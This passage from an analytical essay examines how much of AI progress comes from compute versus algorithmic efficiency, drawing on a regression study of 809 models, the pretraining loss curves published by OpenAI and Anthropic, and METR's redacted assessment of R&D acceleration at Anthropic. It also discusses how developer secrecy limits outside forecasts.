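He suspects double counting in Amodei's guess of 4× a year. A company might run its chips at 60% of peak speed, drop to 40% after buying more chips because they have to communicate more, and then return to 60% through better programming. It might call that recovery a 1.5× gain, even though its growth in compute already includes all the new chips. Reported figures fit this account. Large training runs used about 30% of peak speed in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in several later runs, so most of the programming effort went into maintaining chip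 utilization as clusters grew.

He thinks much of the remaining progress comes from better data. He leaves reinforcement learning out of the efficiency total because it gives models new abilities, and he leaves out longer contexts because he can't quantify their effect.

As a check, Byrnes compares OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 with nanochat, a small open model by Andrej Karpathy that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests dividing this reduction into factors of 6× for cheaper hardware, 5× for core methods, 2.5× for hardware-specific tuning and 8× for data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the reduction is 100× in seven years, or a little under 2× a year. He picked the factors to fit the total, so the example shows that his account is possible but doesn't test it.

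Readers raised several objections. One reader listed 15 methods from the DeepSeek and Kimi reports that Gundlach's experiments didn't cover, and estimated that the Muon optimizer alone saves about 2×. One of the researchers behind those experiments agreed that such methods matter and said the paper left them out because its coverage ended in mid-2023. After these comments, Byrnes raised his total from 3–5× to 10×. That total still includes only publicly described methods. Companies' secret methods could raise it further, but his approach cannot count them.

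Another reader argued that post-training belongs in the total. A small model with reinforcement learning can match a much larger one without it, which saves compute. This seems right if the goal is to predict benchmark scores, and it removes much of the conflict between Byrnes and the estimate of 6× a year. His 10× covers only how efficiently models learn from a given text. Data and methods are also hard to separate, since a collection of practice problems for reinforcement learning was of little use before developers had a method that could learn from it.

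A third exchange shows how hard it is to identify a hidden advantage even after measuring it. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two families of open models from 2023 on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, with about a tenth of their compute. Nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains this. Byrnes thinks the cause may be data, because Gopher's training data included 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much book text as the other models' data. He concedes that unpublished methods or better settings could explain it just as well.

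### Company advantages in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the progress that all developers share from the advantages of individual companies. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most of the scores came from a public leaderboard of open-weight models. Many of the models were fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so the sample contains far fewer than 809 separate pretraining runs. The team left out reasoning models because it had no data on the compute they use while answering.

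The formula adds a term for each developer:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period + developer + model

Here y is the score as a fraction, adjusted for guessing. Using its log-odds on the left side keeps predictions between 0 and 100%. The last term is whatever the others don't explain. Mertens and colleagues found a β of 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

The period term compares models from late 2024 and early 2025 with those from the first year of the sample. It is 0.69, which is equivalent to using 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times the compute. Over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the two periods, this is about 3.5× a year. But the term had already reached 0.70 in the middle period, which would mean that shared progress then stopped. That seems unlikely, so the yearly figure is probably not reliable.

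Developers differed much more. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute and Microsoft about 60 times as much. These factors include everything that made a company's models good for their size, such as better data and using stronger models as teachers.

The study's estimates for the most secretive companies are too imprecise to distinguish a huge secret advantage from none. Its coefficients imply a factor of about 9 for Anthropic and 10 for OpenAI, but the standard error on Anthropic's coefficient is so large that the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 to almost 400, and OpenAI's is similarly wide.

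Models from the same company also varied so much in compute efficiency that knowing who trained a model is little help in predicting its efficiency. Among the ten main developers, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th, after adjusting for date and developer. On a mathematics test, the ratio was 186. Specialization and fine-tuning probably explain part of this variation.

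Compute seemed to matter most at the frontier. The best model scored 30.2% in the first period (Llama 2 70B) and 84.6% in the last (GPT-4.5), an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, company advantages +0.3 and model effects −1.3 (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, and that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

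The study found larger savings below the frontier. The compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50 between Google's Flan-UL2 and Nvidia's Minitron 4B, or by almost 8,000 with small developers included. Part of this drop comes from how the study counted compute. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a trained 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it on about 100 billion tokens, and the study's figure of 10^21.4 operations matches the retraining alone. Training the original model took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than training Flan-UL2 did.

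### Kaplan's statement about Claude

In December 2026, Anthropic, which has access to the real numbers, gave a different account. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in reply to a similar release by OpenAI. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he wrote in the same post that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities over the past few years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that many took far less and that people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models.

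Kaplan even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it. Anthropic's spending is consistent with this view. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending, on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed and rented for $2 an hour each. Much of the rest pays for serving customers, but plenty could go to the experiments that make the final runs efficient.

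Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed guesses about closed models, had estimated that the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), he now considers about a quarter of that. He halves the number of chips he thinks Anthropic used, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He then halves the estimate again by assuming 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic, since a chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Nesov also points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions, so the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 10²⁶.

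Kaplan's statement is the best available evidence on this question, but it comes from an interested party and gives only an upper limit. Without knowing each model's compute, nobody outside Anthropic can turn it into a yearly rate. Access to internal evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on such evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR said much of this evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it.

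### How wrong compute figures change the result

Mertens and colleagues calculated training compute as six operations per parameter per token, but closed developers publish neither the parameter count nor the token count. For 16 models, they used estimates from LifeArchitect.AI, an independent website, and acknowledged that these are very uncertain. By one of these estimates, training GPT-4.5 took 10^27.6 operations, about 5,000 times as many as Llama 2 70B.

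If a compute estimate is k times too high, the formula overstates compute's contribution by 0.79 × log₁₀ k and understates the developer and model terms by the same amount. When the error affects all of a company's models equally, the company looks k times less efficient than it is. For example, if the estimates for every Claude model were four times too high, a true factor of 36 would appear as the 9 that the study implies. Overestimates therefore hide the kind of secret advantage the study was designed to detect.

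The negative model effect at the frontier implies that GPT-4.5, compared with OpenAI's other models, was about 44 times less efficient than Llama 2 70B was compared with Meta's. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but overestimating its compute would produce the same result.

Even so, correcting this one estimate wouldn't overturn the main result. If GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the assumed compute, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the 2.5 increase. The estimate would have to be more than 100 times too high before compute explained less than half. These figures assume that β stays at 0.79, although the study found a value of only 0.47 among the larger models of major developers. Overestimating the compute of the largest models could have lowered that value by making the gap between them and smaller models look larger than it was.

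The more serious error concerns DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute isn't secret. To avoid relying on guesses, the team repeated the analysis without the 16 closed models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period, with a score of 73.2%. The study gives its compute as 10^25.8 operations. That matches the rule of six operations per parameter per token only if all 671 billion parameters process every token, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion for each one. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, 18 times lower.

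With the corrected figure, V3 used about four times the compute of Llama 2 70B. At the study's own β, that accounts for only 0.5 of the 1.8 increase in log-odds between the two scores, or about a quarter of the improvement. (The study's table gives a total of 2.5, which doesn't match these scores.) The rest is equivalent to a 55-fold increase in compute over the 17 months between the two releases. This compares only two models, and a refit with corrected figures for every mixture-of-experts model could give a different β. But the comparison was meant to show that the study's conclusion doesn't depend on guesses about closed models, and it is now evidence against that conclusion.

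The study and Kaplan also cover different periods. Most of Kaplan's evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, when developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning, while the study ends in March 2025 and excludes reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, they found that frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Compute may well have driven most of the progress up to GPT-4.5 and mattered less afterward. The size of any such decline is unknown because no closed developer has published the training compute of a series of its models.

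### How long an advantage lasts

The lag between closed models and comparable open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long a secret method stays valuable. Llama 3.1-405B, the first open-weight model that clearly competed with GPT-4, came out sixteen months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The next lag was four months, from OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 to DeepSeek's release of the weights of R1, which did about as well on many reasoning tests. In late 2026 the lag is still measured in months, although it has widened since the middle of the year, according to Ding's paper on sparse attention.

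A lag can also be expressed as a compute multiplier. If efficiency at the frontier improves by a factor of r each year, a lag of m months corresponds to a factor of r^(m/12). At 6× a year, a three-month lag corresponds to about 1.6×, six months to 2.4× and a year to 6×. If secret methods explained all of a lag of a few months, their combined effect would be no more than one or two of the medium-sized multipliers that Amodei describes.

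But many other things affect the lag. Open-weight developers usually have fewer chips, so they would trail even with identical methods. Training on closed models' answers shortens the lag without revealing how those models work. Tuning a model for popular benchmarks can also make it look closer to the frontier than it is in everyday use.

Comparisons of released models also leave out unreleased models and secret methods. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on its internal index, while its best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. That difference is larger than the one between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so the public lag understates Anthropic's lead. Some secret methods don't affect the lag at all. A developer that finds a way to save two-thirds of its training compute can train a better model or train an equally good one for a third of the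 cost. The second option leaves its lead in test scores unchanged.

Methods may also spread slowly between closed developers. A November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* examines scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. The comment suggests that Anthropic got the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, about a year later. Many people instead credit Anthropic's speedup to AI agents that help with research.

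If so, knowing the basic idea wasn't enough. Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, five months after the o1 preview, but its overall rate of progress didn't change for most of that year. It may have lacked unpublished details about how to use the method at scale, or it may have had too little compute or chosen to use it elsewhere. Benchmark scores alone can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

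## Forecasting AI progress from incomplete public information

In February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4, Stephen McAleese tried to predict what the model would be like in *GPT-4 Predictions*, a post on LessWrong. McAleese estimated how much training compute OpenAI would use, used a scaling law to predict the model's loss, and extrapolated its test scores from earlier models such as GPT-3. The predicted score on MMLU, a knowledge test, was about 79%. McAleese also expected GPT-4 to have a longer context than its predecessors and to accept only text.

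McAleese's forecast of GPT-4's abilities was fairly good, if a little low. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, had a longer context than forecast and also accepted images. The reason the forecast was low is unknown because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training data and compute. OpenAI may have used more compute than McAleese assumed or had more efficient methods, or the conversion from loss to test score may have been wrong. Each explanation would require a different correction to the next forecast. Readers who discussed Altman's reported remark about a new training loss similarly couldn't tell how much such a loss would help.

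OpenAI had the numbers that outside forecasters lacked, so it could forecast much more precisely. It predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Outsiders had no comparable series of measurements until November 22, 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It reports the log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model has been pretrained but not yet post-trained. OpenAI measured all the models on the same held-out code from its own codebase.

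Pachocki argues that this number tracks the main source of progress in AI. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A token that a model gives probability p can be stored in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make smaller files. He acknowledges that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only after they can better understand and monitor their models.

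*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The yearly drop in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by 0.12, while more than three years at the old rate lowered it by about 0.07.

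The factor of seven is less certain than the bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how the trend is fitted. The ratio is sensitive to the fit because the earlier slope is close to zero. With the later slope fixed at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 would give a ratio of 4, and one of 0.016 would give about 10.

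### What the public already knew

Some outsiders think the bend should not have surprised anyone. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user points out that OpenAI was widely believed to have spent two years failing to scale up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also described a model from around March 2026, internally named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then trained larger models on compute it already had. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would be enough for another large run, which outsiders think takes three to four months.

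This explanation is plausible, and it matters for forecasts because a backlog can be used up only once. But gw came up with it after seeing the curve. The public evidence suggested that OpenAI's pretraining had improved, and roughly when, but not by how much.

The flat part of the curve also reflects decisions about which models to release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, also had similar losses to each other. OpenAI could therefore reach the lower loss a year earlier, but at a model size it didn't keep using. A trend in loss by release date reflects both these choices about size and improvements in method.

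Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the release but wanted to see the same plot with compute on the horizontal axis. If the newer models fell on the same curve as the older ones in that plot, larger runs would explain the bend. If they had lower loss at the same compute, better methods or data would explain at least part of it. OpenAI published no compute figures, so outsiders know that its pretraining improved but not whether new layers, a new loss, cleaner data or more chips were responsible.

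METR also asked for more data. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, hoped that other companies would publish their own losses, as Mowshowitz reports.

### Tokenizers and test data

Per-token losses are comparable only if the tokens are the same. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.90 nats per token and its tokens average 4 bytes of text, while model B has a loss of 0.75 nats and its tokens average 3 bytes. A is the better predictor despite its higher per-token loss, because its loss per byte is 0.225 nats and B's is 0.25. Used as compressors, A would shrink a megabyte of this text to about 41 kilobytes and B to about 45. Marin, an open project for developing language models, avoids the problem by reporting bits per byte.

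OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the curve may not correct for this. A larger vocabulary usually fits more text into each token, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. If tokens became 5% longer, a loss of 0.5 would rise by 0.025, which is more than it would fall in a year at the earlier rate. The switch could therefore have hidden some progress before 2026 and made the bend look sharper. It can't explain the rapid fall after February 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

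The test set is another weakness because, as OpenAI acknowledges, it is small. Every model predicts the same code, so unusually easy or hard passages affect all of them, which makes comparisons less noisy. But models improve at different speeds on different kinds of text. A sample of one company's code could favor the newer models if, for example, they had trained on more code in a similar style. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve may be a measurement artifact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

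The best evidence that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026 wasn't purely an artifact is Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4 and which was measured on different data. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat, which fits gw's account of a stall at OpenAI. The two curves can't show which company's models predict text better, because the test sets differ.

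### Equal losses and unequal models

Loss does not measure most of what post-training adds. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The three Claude Sonnet models with nearly equal losses showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit.

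One drawback is that a limit on loss would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods. Either response would make loss a worse guide to capability.

The opposite discrepancy appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell much faster but the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's index showed no matching break. Three METR staff members offer a possible explanation in a research note published on December 5 and summarized by Techkoll. A model's score depends on how well its base model predicts each token and on how well it uses many output tokens to work through a problem. If OpenAI mostly improved the use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025, and mostly improved token prediction in 2026, the indices could have kept rising steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a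 hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its research reports.

An earlier result from Epoch AI fits the hypothesis. Progress had sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but not on the fourth, which was built from the programming test WeirdML V2. That test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so models may benefit less there from the skills that reinforcement learning had improved. If METR is right, tests that allow only short answers should show the 2026 break more clearly than ECI does.

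A simpler possibility is that loss and ECI aren't linearly related. A drop of 0.1 in loss may correspond to different numbers of ECI points at different levels, so a trend could bend on one scale and be straight on the other.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had already studied Anthropic with much more access. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

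METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of ECI:

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
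| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR gives two possible reasons for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

Outsiders could see part of this acceleration without METR. nostalgebraist notes that Anthropic's speedup in late 2025 is visible in ordinary ECI scores, without AECI or unreleased models. METR's inside access was more useful for finding the cause. METR was confident that training compute had not started growing faster, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate.

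Forecasts depend heavily on the cause of the acceleration. If AI is doing the development work, each better model can speed up work on the next one, and the rate of progress may keep rising. A one-time change, such as the large-scale reinforcement learning that nostalgebraist suspects, would raise the rate once, and its gains might eventually run out.

The redactions are also most damaging here, because they removed most of METR's best evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the material that METR saw but couldn't describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic may therefore have more reliable figures for efficiency gains, which outsiders estimate at anywhere from 3× to 60× a year. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user quotes one Anthropic researcher from METR's report whose favored interpretation appears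 only as "redacted non-AI factor", so readers know that an alternative explanation exists but can't judge it.

How METR drew its trend line is still open to question. dprkay found that METR's published points also fit a jump at Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's largest models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Two more years at 1.9 times the earlier rate would bring as much progress as 3.8 years at that rate, while two years at 1.63 times would bring as much as about 3.3 years. The published points are too few and too noisy to show which version is right, and dprkay also considers it possible that the whole break is noise.

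Even a developer's own public summary can leave out useful information. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

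### How secrecy affects different forecasting methods

| Method | What outsiders can use | What developers can hide | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trends | Chip sales, spending, data centers | Compute per model, efficiency of methods | Wrong growth rate |
| Reasoning from architecture | Papers and open-weight models | Designs, losses and data of closed models | Missing most of the progress |
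| Benchmark trends | Scores of released models | Unreleased models | Reacting late to a change |
| Insider measurements | Published losses, outside assessments | Whatever the developer removes | Relying on a selection nobody can check |

A forecast from compute trends multiplies expected growth in compute by expected growth in efficiency, and an error in either rate compounds over time. If one forecaster assumes that efficiency improves 3× a year and another assumes 6×, then after three years the first expects a gain of 27× and the second 216×, an eightfold difference. The second expects to reach 27× after about 22 months, 14 months before the first. On the curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted, eight times as much compute would raise a test score from 50% to about 67%.

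Errors in the estimated level of compute distort forecasts less than errors in its growth rate. If outsiders overestimate the compute of every Claude model by a factor of four, their estimate of the growth rate is still right. If they overestimate the compute of only the newest models, as Kaplan's statement about compute suggests some have, they also overestimate its growth rate and underestimate how fast methods are improving.

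Architecture is the weakest basis for a forecast, and secrecy is only part of the reason. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 and included optimizers and training settings as well as architecture. At 10¹⁹ operations, the better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and the better data by a factor of 12.

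The recipes alone improved efficiency by about 24% a year. Recipes and data together improved it by 88% a year, or about 44× over six years, because the two gains were mostly independent and so multiplied. Someone who had read every architecture paper and extrapolated from those gains would have missed most of the progress in this experiment, even though all of it was public. The experiment doesn't cover post-training.

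Patel and Han warn against concluding that architecture hardly matters. Small models benefit more from carefully filtered text than large ones do, so data may account for a smaller share of the gains at the frontier. Many design changes were also meant to make larger runs possible by keeping training stable or fitting the model into memory, and a comparison at a fixed small budget can't measure that benefit. A forecaster would have to know which of these obstacles closed developers have already overcome, but developers rarely disclose this.

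### What benchmark trends include and miss

A better method raises a released model's score whether or not the developer publishes it, so benchmark trends already include the effect of unpublished methods. A forecaster can extend the trend without knowing how much of the past improvement came from architecture, data or compute, assuming only that unpublished improvements will keep arriving at about the same rate.

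But the trend covers only models that outsiders can test. METR (2026) calls measured acceleration a lagging metric, because it appears only once a model has the new capability. In November 2026, Anthropic's best unreleased model was about seven points ahead of its best public model. At 29 points a year, the recent rate that dprkay uses, that gap is nearly three months of progress.

Sudden changes are a bigger problem for long forecasts. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low from then on, and forecasters need several later models to tell a new trend from one unusually good release.

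METR's estimates of time horizons went through the same correction. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its original report mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024, but had only six data points to support this. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, an update with more models put the doubling time at about three and a half months. Time horizons would grow about 11× in two years at the old rate and about 116× at the new one.

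Some apparent changes in the speed of AI progress come from the scale used to measure it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through part of the easy range in 2024, so some of that year's acceleration in time horizons may have come from the tasks. Epoch AI's index also sped up that year, which suggests that the tasks don't explain all of the acceleration.
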